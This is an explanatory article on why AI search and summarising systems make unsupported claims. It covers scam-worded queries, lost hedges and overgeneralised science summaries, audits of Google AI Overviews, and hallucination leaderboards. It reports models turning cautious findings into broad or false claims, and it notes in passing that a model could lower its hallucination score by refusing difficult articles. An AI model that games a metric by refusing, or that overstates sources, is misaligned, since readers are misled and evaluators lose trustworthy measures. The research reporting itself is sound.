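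A misleading reason had much less effect when the question was neutral, and it lowered accuracy less than a proposed answer did. When a question like "What is the answer, based on …?" was followed by a reason that pointed to a wrong option, the 8B model was still right 76.6% of the time. In the yes/no version, most models were also more accurate when the correct answer was "yes", which suggests a general tendency to agree. The tests allowed only a few tokens for each answer and no reasoning, and the largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the results are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in current search products.

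People often ask questions that rest on false assumptions without trying to mislead a model. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested models on questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions rested on a false assumption, and the models answered these as fluently as the others. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B directly whether each premise was sound, its average score was 0.93 for questions with sound premises and 0.84 for those with false ones. The model scored false premises slightly lower, but usually still rated them as sound.

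Some developers have since made considerable progress. Arena, a company that ranks models, describes a test with 100 questions that combine real technical terms into nonsense. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted such questions at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. In the later results that Arena reports, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each rejected 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 37%. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the answers, but that probably doesn't explain such large differences. All of these models now have successors.

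Longer reasoning did not reliably help with the nonsense questions, and it made several families of models worse. In Sathyanathan and colleagues' experiment, however, reasoning slightly improved overall accuracy. The tests differ because a model can check a claim about the Sphinx against facts from its training data, whereas with a nonsensical question it has to detect that there is nothing to work out. A question containing a false accusation against a little-known shop is hard for another reason, since the question makes sense and the training data may include nothing that contradicts the accusation.

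### Why a search for a scam tends to find one

Adding "scam" to a search can change both the pages that the system retrieves and the answer that the model writes from them. Let $R(q)$ be the pages retrieved for a search $q$, and let $A(q, D)$ be the probability that the answer accuses the shop when the model receives the search $q$ and the pages $D$. If $n$ is a search for the shop's name and $s$ is the same search with "scam" added, the total effect of the word is

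$$A(s, R(s)) - A(n, R(n)) = \underbrace{A(n, R(s)) - A(n, R(n))}_{\text{different pages}} + \underbrace{A(s, R(s)) - A(n, R(s))}_{\text{different wording}}$$

The first difference measures the effect of switching between two sets of pages when the model is shown the same neutral search. The second measures the effect of changing only the search shown to the model.

When someone searches for whether a magazine shop is a scam, pages that warn about scams match the search well because they contain the word "scam" and often repeat it. Few people publish a page explaining that an ordinary magazine shop is not a scam. If no page addresses the question about that shop, the best matches may be warnings about others.

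Researchers have measured similar shifts in political searches. *The Role of Search Engines* (2025) compared neutral and negative searches about LGBTIQ+ topics in Germany, France and the UK. Negative wording clearly changed the political orientation of the results on Yandex and Mojeek, but had little effect on Google and Bing. In searches about a particular person, however, it shifted the results on all four. These searches are closer to one about a named shop, although political orientation is only a rough stand-in for accusation. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) similarly found that five vector-based retrievers favoured pages that matched the political leaning suggested by a question's wording.

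One-sided pages can lead to a one-sided answer even if the model adds nothing. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that the more faithfully a model follows the retrieved material, the more likely it is to repeat its stance. But a faithful summary of warnings about Medienverlag24 would accuse only Medienverlag24, so retrieval alone doesn't explain how Verlagshaus24 came to be accused.

The form of the question affects the writing. "Is X a scam?" suggests an answer and calls for a "yes" or "no", although the pages may offer neither. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024) found that many search results did not clearly answer the yes/no question behind the search. On one set of 50 questions, even Bing, which did best, answered only about 30. The Munich search, which combined the shop's name with "scam", was more loaded than a yes/no question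 because a model could read it as a request to describe the shop's scam.

Amirshahi and colleagues isolated the effect of a question's wording on the written answer by giving models the same documents with differently worded health questions. In one version, the user had heard a claim from a doctor and wanted to know how the treatment worked, and in another the user didn't believe the claim. On 27 questions about medical treatments, GPT-5 without any document answered correctly 81.6% of the time when the wording was neutral and 66.7% when it favoured the wrong answer. With a reliable document, GPT-5 was right 98.7% of the time under both wordings, while GPT-4.1 fell from 98.2% with neutral wording to 93.0% with wording that favoured the wrong answer.

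The choice of document mattered much more than the wording of the question. When the document contained misinformation, GPT-5's accuracy on neutral questions fell to 43.4%. This does not prove that retrieval causes most errors in real searches, because adding one word to a query rarely replaces every reliable page with a harmful one. The experiment also measured whether answers were true, so an answer that faithfully repeated the document's misinformation counted as wrong.

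In its tests with harmful documents, GPT-4.1 was right 37.7% of the time when the question was neutral and 50.9% when the user's wording favoured the correct answer. That wording led the model to depart from the document in some answers, which helped because the document was wrong. But a question that favours a false accusation could also lead a model to depart from accurate pages.

Every document in that experiment addressed the question. In the Munich case, none of the linked pages established that Verlagshaus24 was a scam, so the results without a document may be a better guide to how much the wording mattered. The comparison is imperfect because those pages did contain accusations against another company.

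In April 2025, Hu and colleagues tested whether the tone of a question affected Google's AI Overviews. They rewrote questions about pregnancy and baby care in neutral, positive and negative forms, asking, for example, whether juice was "safe" or "unsafe" for infants. For 118 questions, all three forms produced an AI Overview. They found no statistically significant association between the tone of the question and the tone of the answer ($p = 0.08$), and the types of websites cited did not vary with the question's tone either. Earlier studies of other AI search engines had found that answers leaned the same way as the question, but those studies had not controlled for the question's topic.

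The result is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so a modest effect remains possible. Hu and colleagues suggest that Google may have reduced the influence of wording, or that medical advice on these topics is too uniform for wording to matter much.

None of these studies measures both differences in the equation within the same system. The political search studies show that wording can change the pages, Amirshahi and colleagues show that it can change the answer even with the same pages, and Hu and colleagues measured only the combined result. To separate the two effects, researchers could retrieve pages for the shop's name alone and for the name with "scam", then give each set to the model with each version of the search. The relative size of the two effects might be very different for shops and for baby care. Searches with "safe" and "unsafe" probably return much the same pages about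 infants and juice, whereas adding "scam" to a shop's name can bring up pages about different companies.

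## How shortening turns limited findings into general claims

Even when a search finds the right page and the question is neutral, a model can produce an unsupported claim by leaving out words that limit what the source says, such as "some", "in this sample", "may" or "according to one complainant". The guess that Johnny was Greg and Betsy's son relied on a common-sense premise, but this kind of error needs no outside material. A reader who checks the summary word by word may therefore find every word in the source.

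### One finding at three lengths

Suppose an article contains this passage: "In a six-week trial at one clinic, 84 adults with mild insomnia took a herbal extract or a placebo. Those who took the extract fell asleep nine minutes sooner on average, with most of the benefit in people over 60." A model summarises the passage, and two more rounds of summarising shorten the result.

| Round | Summary | What disappeared | Supported by the article? |
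|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a six-week trial, adults with mild insomnia fell asleep nine minutes sooner on average with the extract than with a placebo, and most of the benefit was in people over 60. | The clinic and the number of participants | Yes |
| 2 | In a trial, the extract helped people with insomnia fall asleep sooner. | "Mild", the age pattern, the nine minutes, the six weeks and the placebo | Yes, but it suggests a larger and wider benefit |
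| 3 | The extract helps people with insomnia fall asleep. | The trial and the past tense | No |

The second summary is still about the people in the trial, and calling them "people with insomnia" is vague but accurate. The third is about people with insomnia in general, including those with severe insomnia, who were not in the trial. The trial doesn't support that broader claim, but the second summary had already left out the details that could have prevented the mistake.

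Dropping a word like "mild" is safe in some statements and not in others. Let $M$ be the people with mild insomnia, $A$ everyone with insomnia and $H$ the people the extract helps. Since everyone in $M$ is also in $A$,

$$\text{some } M \text{ are } H \;\vDash\; \text{some } A \text{ are } H \qquad\qquad \text{all } M \text{ are } H \;\nvDash\; \text{all } A \text{ are } H$$

"Most" works the same way as "all" here. A shortened claim also doesn't follow from the original if it drops "may" or the name of a speaker. "The extract may help" can be true even if the extract does nothing. A customer's complaint doesn't establish how a shop treats its customers, which is one reason the complaints in the Munich case did not support an accusation of subscription traps.

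### Generic statements

Linguists call a sentence like "the extract helps people with insomnia" a *generic*, which makes a general claim about a kind of person or thing without specifying how many of them it covers. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues give the example "birds can fly" in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*. One bird that can't fly, such as a penguin, makes "all birds can fly" false, but "birds can fly" remains true because it describes what birds are typically like.

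This tolerance makes generics easy to defend. Someone could reasonably say that a drug helps patients even if a third of them don't respond to it. But readers tend to interpret generics broadly. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, cite research in which undergraduates took generics to refer to almost all members of a group.

Their own experiment compared 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each rated research conclusions written as generics, in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might". One five-point scale measured how widely they thought a conclusion applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Overall, the past tense lowered this rating by 0.36 points and hedging by 0.30. Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical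 researchers 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them 0.25 and 0.53 points higher than laypeople. The differences are modest, but they suggest that the public may read a scientist's generic more broadly than the scientist intended.

The participants also chose the wording they thought best described a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Only 6% of the people chose "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the first wording 52% of the time. One reason it gave was that hedging can "dilute the message" for non-experts. A model's explanation of its own choice is weak evidence of what caused it, but this preference would produce the third summary in the table.

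### The study of 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts, the short overviews at the beginning of scientific papers, and 600 were summaries of full medical articles. The 200 abstracts came equally from leading medical journals and from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Two experts checked every text for three kinds of general conclusion:

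- **Generics.** A result about a specific or quantified group becomes a statement about a whole category.
- **Present tense.** One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats, and the summary stated that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
- **Advice.** One abstract described its findings as having "immediate implications for government communicators". According to the summary, these communicators "should consider" more formal designs.

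A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and largely agreed with the experts. The table shows how many texts contained at least one general conclusion when the models summarised the 100 medical abstracts. In the last column, the request also included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. A dash means the study did not test that combination.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
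|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

When asked to be accurate, LLaMA 3.3 generalised in 73 cases where the abstract had not. Only 80 of the abstracts lacked a general conclusion, so the model broadened about nine in ten of those it could have. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes the result as "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. But the researchers assessed only whether the broader claims went beyond the abstracts, not whether they were true.

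Adding a generic claim was the most common change. GPT-4 Turbo did this in 25.5% of its summaries of all 200 abstracts, changed the past tense to the present in 20.5% and turned a description into advice in 2.5%. Models narrowed claims less often.

Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a general conclusion, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone generalised less. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the increase to people thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they did not test that explanation. The instruction also did not mention scope, and a claim with no stated limits can look accurate to someone who isn't checking for them. DeepSeek's 87% contrasts with the survey about wording, in which a later version usually chose "this study suggests". So a model can favour careful wording when asked about it and still leave it out of a summary.

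For the full articles, the researchers compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for clinicians. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain general conclusions. The odds of a general conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely", which overstates the difference. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a general conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little more than twice as many.

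### Newer models and lost hedges

No one seems to have repeated the study with the same coding on models released in 2026. The closest test is by Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, who measured whether models preserve the certainty of a text when they rewrite it. If $c$ is the certainty that a text expresses, $x_o$ the original and $x_M$ the model's version, the change is

$$\delta(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) - c(x_o)$$

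A positive $\delta$ means the model made the claim sound more certain. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each pair of texts in both orders and judged which sounded more certain. Human annotators often disagreed with each other, but GPT-5.4-mini matched their average judgment better than a typical annotator did.

When asked to rewrite single scientific findings as news, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty in 46% of all cases and raised it in 15% of all cases. Claude Opus 4.7 changed it in 56% and raised it in 32%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed it in 70% and raised it in 50%. GPT-5.4 therefore lowered the certainty about twice as often as it raised it, so not every model mainly exaggerates. In a separate test on 500 abstracts, five smaller models raised the certainty of 11% to 23% of the claims that the judge could match to the original, and lowered it much less often. Belem and colleagues regard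 that test as preliminary because they have not fully validated the matching.

Shortening is only one cause. The smaller models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of scientific findings even when they only had to paraphrase one sentence, and neither differences in length nor the models' own beliefs about the findings fully explained the changes. The style of science journalism is a more likely contributor, since some models replaced hedged statements with phrases like "Scientists have discovered". Changes can also accumulate over repeated paraphrases. In radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

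It is unclear how randomness in word choice affects summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a general conclusion were 76% lower when they set the models to choose the most probable words than when they allowed more randomness. Belem and colleagues found that reducing randomness increased distortion, mostly towards greater certainty. The two studies measured different properties of different texts, so neither result necessarily applies to summaries in general.

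In medicine, a lost hedge can turn "possible pneumonia" into a diagnosis. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models summarise clinical notes for the next clinician. About 40% of the findings that the models kept lost their qualifying phrase and became definite statements. Telling the models to preserve uncertainty reduced this to 24–29%. More than a third of the phrases in the test expressed definite absence, such as "no evidence of", so the figures do not measure lost hedges alone.

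Informal hedges may be particularly easy to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that shortening transcripts tended to remove conversational expressions of doubt, while formal ones were more likely to remain.

### Whether a short text has to generalise

A summary must leave something out, and some critics think Peters and Chin-Yee's standard is too strict. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch points out that a paper's abstract is among its most cautious parts, while its discussion section is supposed to interpret the results and relate them to other research. Readers may want a summary to do some of this too. Grawitch also tried the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The generalisations did not reliably appear, though Grawitch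 calls the check anecdotal.

Some of the study's examples support the criticism. One abstract reported that, among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers than no surgery. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but kept the patient group and the comparison. Few readers would draw different conclusions from the two versions. Another abstract concluded that the drug dulaglutide was better than a placebo at improving blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, which left out the placebo and the 26 weeks and added a claim about safety that was not in the quoted conclusion. The study counts both summaries as overgeneralisations, although the second is much more serious.

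Lack of space explains less of this broadening than it seems to. The experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* also had to be brief, but their summaries were not broader than the articles by a statistically significant margin. Limiting a claim takes few extra words. "The extract helped" is about as short as "the extract helps", and "in a small trial" adds four words.

Scientists also write in generics. General conclusions appeared in 20 of the 100 medical abstracts and 88 of the 100 abstracts from the other journals. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in research evaluating AI draw conclusions about AI as a class from tests of particular models. A model that learned from such papers would have many broad claims to imitate. A summary that repeats an abstract's broad claim is faithful, even if the evidence for that claim is too thin. But when an abstract makes a narrow claim, the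 broad claims in other papers don't justify broadening it.

### When an omission changes the claim

Readers can judge an omission by restoring the missing words and checking whether the main conclusion still holds. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) rates claims on a five-point scale by how much repair they need. Claims at the low end need no change or only a minor detail. Those in the middle are defensible but need an important qualification. Those at the high end need their conclusion recast or replaced because it ignores strong counterevidence or a decisive limitation.

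By this standard, a summary of the insomnia article could harmlessly leave out the clinic. The claim "The extract helps people with insomnia fall asleep" needs at least an important qualification, because the trial covered only mild insomnia and lasted six weeks. If the article had also mentioned a larger trial that found no benefit, omitting that trial would be worse, because a fair summary would have to call the evidence mixed.

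*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims and the quotations offered as evidence for them, distinguishes exaggerating a point in the quotation from adding one that isn't there. Extending a result from mild insomnia to all insomnia exaggerates its scope, while calling the extract safe would add a new claim. Turning an association into a cause is another kind of exaggeration, and Peters and Chin-Yee's list of tense changes contains an example. An abstract about women with a history of gestational diabetes reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The change of verb matters more than the change of tense because it implies causation, and women who make healthy choices may differ in other ways that also affect their risk.

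Many omissions do not make a finding seem more general than it is. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers about papers on cancer-causing microbes with experts' answers. GPT-5 left out 67 pieces of information that the experts had included, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out 68, but neither model invented or distorted anything. Most of the omissions were minor. The more serious ones were in answers about methods, where the models often failed to consider the sample size, the country of the study and possible errors in the paper. Readers need these details to judge whether a result is likely to hold for people outside the study.

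## How often it happens and whether stronger models do it less

In 2026 three groups compared Google's AI Overviews with the pages they cite. The cited pages did not support 11% of the overviews' claims in one audit, 33% in another and an estimated 43% in the third. The groups asked different questions and had different rules for what counts as support, and Google may have changed the product between the audits.

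### Trending searches

The lowest figure comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026). Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 searches trending in the United States, each in a fresh browser with no search history. Google showed an overview for 7,583 (13.7%). Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches worded as questions and 9.5% of the rest.

A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into single, checkable claims. It then compared each claim with the text of all the cited pages the researchers' software could read, and gave the claim one of five labels.

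| Label | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*; a cited page reports the same. |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at around 10:30 p.m.; a cited page gives that time for the 2025 ceremony. |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024; the cited pages disagree about the year. |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon; the cited pages describe a loop around it without entering orbit. |
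| Omitted | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS; the cited pages name other sellers. |

Xu and colleagues count the last three labels as unsupported, which gives 11.0% of 98,020 claims. Claims that conflicted with at least one cited page made up 4.1% of the total, and claims that no cited page addressed made up 7.0%. The claim about Coachella is a typical plausible addition, because AXS sells tickets for many large events and a reader would have little reason to doubt it.

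Google has said that overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because the model writes from retrieved pages. An 11% rate is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of that statement, but some of the 11% comes from how the researchers collected the pages. Their software did not read posts on Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and similar sites, which made up 14.2% of cited links. About 60% of the incorrect and omitted claims were in overviews that cited at least one such post. If the unread posts supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

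That assumption is too generous, because some claims contradict pages the software did read, and an unread post can't change that. Excusing only the claims that no page addressed would leave about 6.7%.

Live information caused a smaller problem. In the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, the cited pages supported only 48.2% of claims. Google takes temperatures and forecasts from a live feed, and the researchers' software often read the cited pages hours or days later, when the numbers had changed. Searches about school closures had the same problem. These overviews may have been accurate when Google displayed them.

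Errors by Grok could also have made the rate too low. Two annotators re-examined 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. Both mistakes overstated the support for a claim, one among the claims labelled clear and one among those labelled vague. One mistake in 20 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to about 25%. Claims labelled clear made up 85% of the total, so a modest error rate among them could add several points to the unsupported share. Grok also missed about one fact in six when it split the overviews into claims, and nobody checked those facts against the pages.

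The audit used trending searches, which probably made the task easier because trending subjects usually have plenty of recent coverage. About half of the searches were about sports. The system has much less to work with when someone searches for a little-known magazine shop, and the audit doesn't measure how often overviews go wrong in such cases.

### Health questions

For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations that OpenAI assembled to test models. Their median length was 31 words, which is long for a search. Google answered 96.4% of the questions with an overview.

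The researchers counted each paragraph or bullet point as one statement, which gave 24,060 statements. They could check about half of these against a cited page. Another 20.8% were factual claims with no citation, 17.8% were headings or conversational text, and 10.9% could not be judged because a cited page was unreadable and the readable ones did not support the statement.

A checking model called HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the statements that it could check. Agnoli and colleagues then had people judge 100 statements to measure HallOumi's errors. It recognised 51 of the 67 statements that people considered supported, a *sensitivity* of 76.1%, and 30 of the 33 that they considered unsupported, a *specificity* of 90.9%. It was therefore too strict overall, and a standard formula from medical screening corrects for this:

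$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.471 + 0.909 - 1}{0.761 + 0.909 - 1} \approx 0.567$$

The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the statements. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction uses only 100 human judgments.

In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which did not appear in any of the cited pages. This is common advice for head injuries, so the model could easily have produced it from stored knowledge. A worried parent would probably follow it without opening the links.

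The share of an overview's statements that its cited pages supported had almost no correlation (0.01) with its score for medical accuracy and completeness. GPT-4.1 assigned the scores using criteria that physicians had written for each HealthBench question. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations 39.2%. The model may have relied mainly on stored knowledge, or Google's software may have looked for matching pages after the model had written the text, but the audit can't show which explanation is right.

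For 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had named at least one specific inaccurate or dangerous claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made such a claim. But most of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for missing information rather than false statements.

### Factual questions before and after an upgrade

The third audit compares two versions of the model behind the overviews. At the request of *The New York Times*, the startup Oumi, which developed HallOumi, tested the overviews with SimpleQA, an OpenAI set of 4,326 short factual questions with known answers. It ran the test in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3.

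The newspaper published the results in April, and the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reprints its article. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that were "ungrounded", meaning that the linked pages did not completely support them, rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying the figures gives the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported:

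$$0.85 \times (1 - 0.37) \approx 0.54 \qquad\qquad 0.91 \times (1 - 0.56) \approx 0.40$$

Users of the newer version were therefore more likely to get the right answer but less likely to be able to confirm everything in the overview from its links. The cited text supported 67% of the individual claims in the newer overviews.

Not all the errors were additions. One overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but it opened in 1986. Of the three linked pages, one did not give the date, one was inexact and one gave both years. In another case, Google found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of members, which includes the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but the overview claimed there was no record of his induction.

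Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that the questions are unusually hard, because OpenAI kept only those that at least one model had failed in a preliminary test. The objection about wrong answers partly holds for the accuracy figures. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on SimpleQA and on a version with corrected answers. Wrong answers matter less for the 67%, because checking a claim against a cited page doesn't require the official answer.

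Google's point that the test questions differ from real searches is stronger. Few people look up the year a particular cellist joined a hall of fame, and the model may have less text on the subject to work from when a question is obscure. The 33% figure for unsupported claims is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary searches.

The audit's method also weakens the comparison between versions. Google's links often lead to a highlighted passage on a page, and the auditors checked claims only against these passages, so a claim supported elsewhere on the same page would count as unsupported. If Google began to highlight shorter passages, or if the overviews became longer, the auditors would have counted more answers as ungrounded even if the model stayed just as faithful to its sources.

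### Why the figures differ so much

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues | Oumi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | Trending searches | Long health questions | Hard factual questions |
| Unit | Atomic claim | Paragraph or bullet point | Claim, roughly a sentence |
| Text that could support it | Any readable page cited in the overview | Only pages linked to that statement | Only highlighted passages |
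| Unreadable pages | Claims could count as unsupported | Statement excluded unless another linked page supported it | Overview excluded |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi | HallOumi++ |
| Unsupported | 11.0% | 43.3% after correction | 33% |

Subject matter doesn't seem to explain the difference between 11% and 43%. In the audit of trending searches, health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%, although the category included only 74 overviews.

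Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder, but their own data show only a small effect of difficulty. HallOumi rated 52.2% of statements as supported in answers to the least complex questions and 46.3% in answers to the most complex. Limiting the analysis to single questions of 44 words or fewer raised the overall rate from 47.1% to 49.9%. Even their easiest questions may have been harder than a trending search, but these differences don't suggest that easier questions would raise the rate to 90%.

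The choice of text to check claims against probably matters more. Suppose an overview has eight links, and the page supporting a claim about dosage is linked beside a different paragraph. The audit of trending searches would count the claim as supported, but the health audit would not. Both rules are reasonable. The first measures whether the overview stayed within its sources, and the second measures whether a reader who follows the link beside a claim will find support for it.

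The unit also has a large effect. If a fraction $p$ of claims are unsupported and are spread at random, the chance that a passage with $n$ claims contains at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.11$, the chance of at least one unsupported claim is about 30% for a sentence with three claims and about 78% for an overview with 13, the average in the audit of trending searches. In fact, 58% of overviews had at least one, which means that the unsupported claims were concentrated in some of the overviews. A headline could use either "11% of claims" or "58% of overviews" to describe the same data.

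The health audit partly offset this effect by counting a paragraph as supported if at least half of its factual sentences were. A paragraph with one supported sentence and one invented sentence would pass.

Unreadable pages do not explain the gap, since they should have narrowed it. They could have raised the number of unsupported claims in the audit that found the lowest rate. The health audit counted a statement citing an unreadable page if another page supported it but excluded it if none did, which made the overviews look better. HallOumi's support rate would have fallen from 47.1% to about 39% if all the excluded statements had been counted as unsupported, and risen to about 56% if all had been counted as supported.

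The two higher figures also come from versions of the same checker, so they are less independent than they seem. Oumi checked HallOumi++ by hand on 25 accurate overviews and reported few errors, but that is a small sample. In the health audit, HallOumi's corrected rate of unsupported statements is still 43%, and the human coders found no support for 33 of their 100 statements. The checker's strictness therefore explains only part of the difference.

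Finally, the audits used different rules for separating reasonable inferences from unsupported claims. One audit counted the prediction that the Oscars would end at 10:30 p.m. as supported because it followed loosely from the previous year's schedule. A stricter checker could count it as unsupported. Counting all the vague claims as unsupported would raise the rate for trending searches from 11.0% to 15.4%. Finding out how much of the remaining gap comes from the overviews would require running both checkers on the same text with the same rules.

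### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. For the report, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

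The 45% is a rate per answer, and it includes faults unrelated to added claims, such as presenting opinion as fact. The 31% is more relevant, but it includes missing citations as well as citations that don't support the text. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing, so an average across assistants is a poor guide to any one of them. The study's main advantage over the three audits is that people who knew the stories judged the answers.

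### Comparing models on the same articles

These audits cannot show whether stronger models add fewer unsupported claims, because a search product combines a model with a search engine, and both change. A better test gives many models the same articles to summarise. Vectara has published such a comparison since 2023. It has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software for answering questions from documents, as well as the checker that produces the scores.

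Each model is given every article to summarise, and the checker scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The leaderboard separately reports how often each model declines to summarise an article, because a model could otherwise lower its hallucination rate by refusing the difficult ones.

By 2025 the original test of 1,000 articles was too easy to distinguish the best models. In August 2025, several models on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had hallucination rates below 1%. Late that year, the company replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens. They include legal, medical and financial texts, and about half are technically complex, such as a manual for configuring a processor. The new prompt tells models to use only the passage, not to infer, and not to draw on their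 own knowledge. Under these rules, calling Johnny "their son" would be an error even if it was probably true.

Rates rose sharply on the new test, but the articles and the prompt had both changed, so the rise does not mean that the models became worse. The order of the models is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a new model that was much stronger on most other tests, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%. Rates were higher for long and complex articles than for short and simple ones.

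All these models have successors, so the percentages are not estimates for the models of December 2026. They show that one model can be far better than another at mathematics or programming and still add more unsupported claims to a summary.

Part of the difference could come from summary length. The leaderboard counts summaries rather than claims, so the formula above applies. If 1% of a model's claims were unsupported, about 5% of its summaries would fail if they had five claims each, and about 14% if they had fifteen. The prompt limits summaries to a fifth of the article's length, but summaries of long articles can still vary a lot in length. A rate per claim would show whether a larger share of the stronger models' claims are unsupported or whether their summaries just contain more claims.

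### Models that reason before they answer

Most of the strong models with high rates were *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. An earlier comparison seemed to show that reasoning itself raised the rate. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* reports a rate of 14.3% on the original articles for the reasoning model R1, compared with 3.9% for V3, its predecessor without such reasoning.

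But o3-mini-high, which also reasons at length, was among the models below 1% in August 2025. So reasoning did not always produce a high rate, and R1's training may have differed from V3's in other ways that affected the rate.

The choice of checker can also change how models rank. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge, a checker that is given examples of human-marked errors in other models' output for the same article. It agreed with human judgments more often than earlier automatic methods. On its leaderboard, which covers both summaries and answers based on articles, o3-mini-high had a hallucination rate of 12.5%, according to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). A later version of R1 had a rate of 9.8%, lower than the non-reasoning models GPT-4o (15.9%) and Llama-3.3-70B (16.4%). Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro had the lowest rates,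 at 6.3% and 6.7%. Taken alone, this leaderboard might suggest that reasoning helps.

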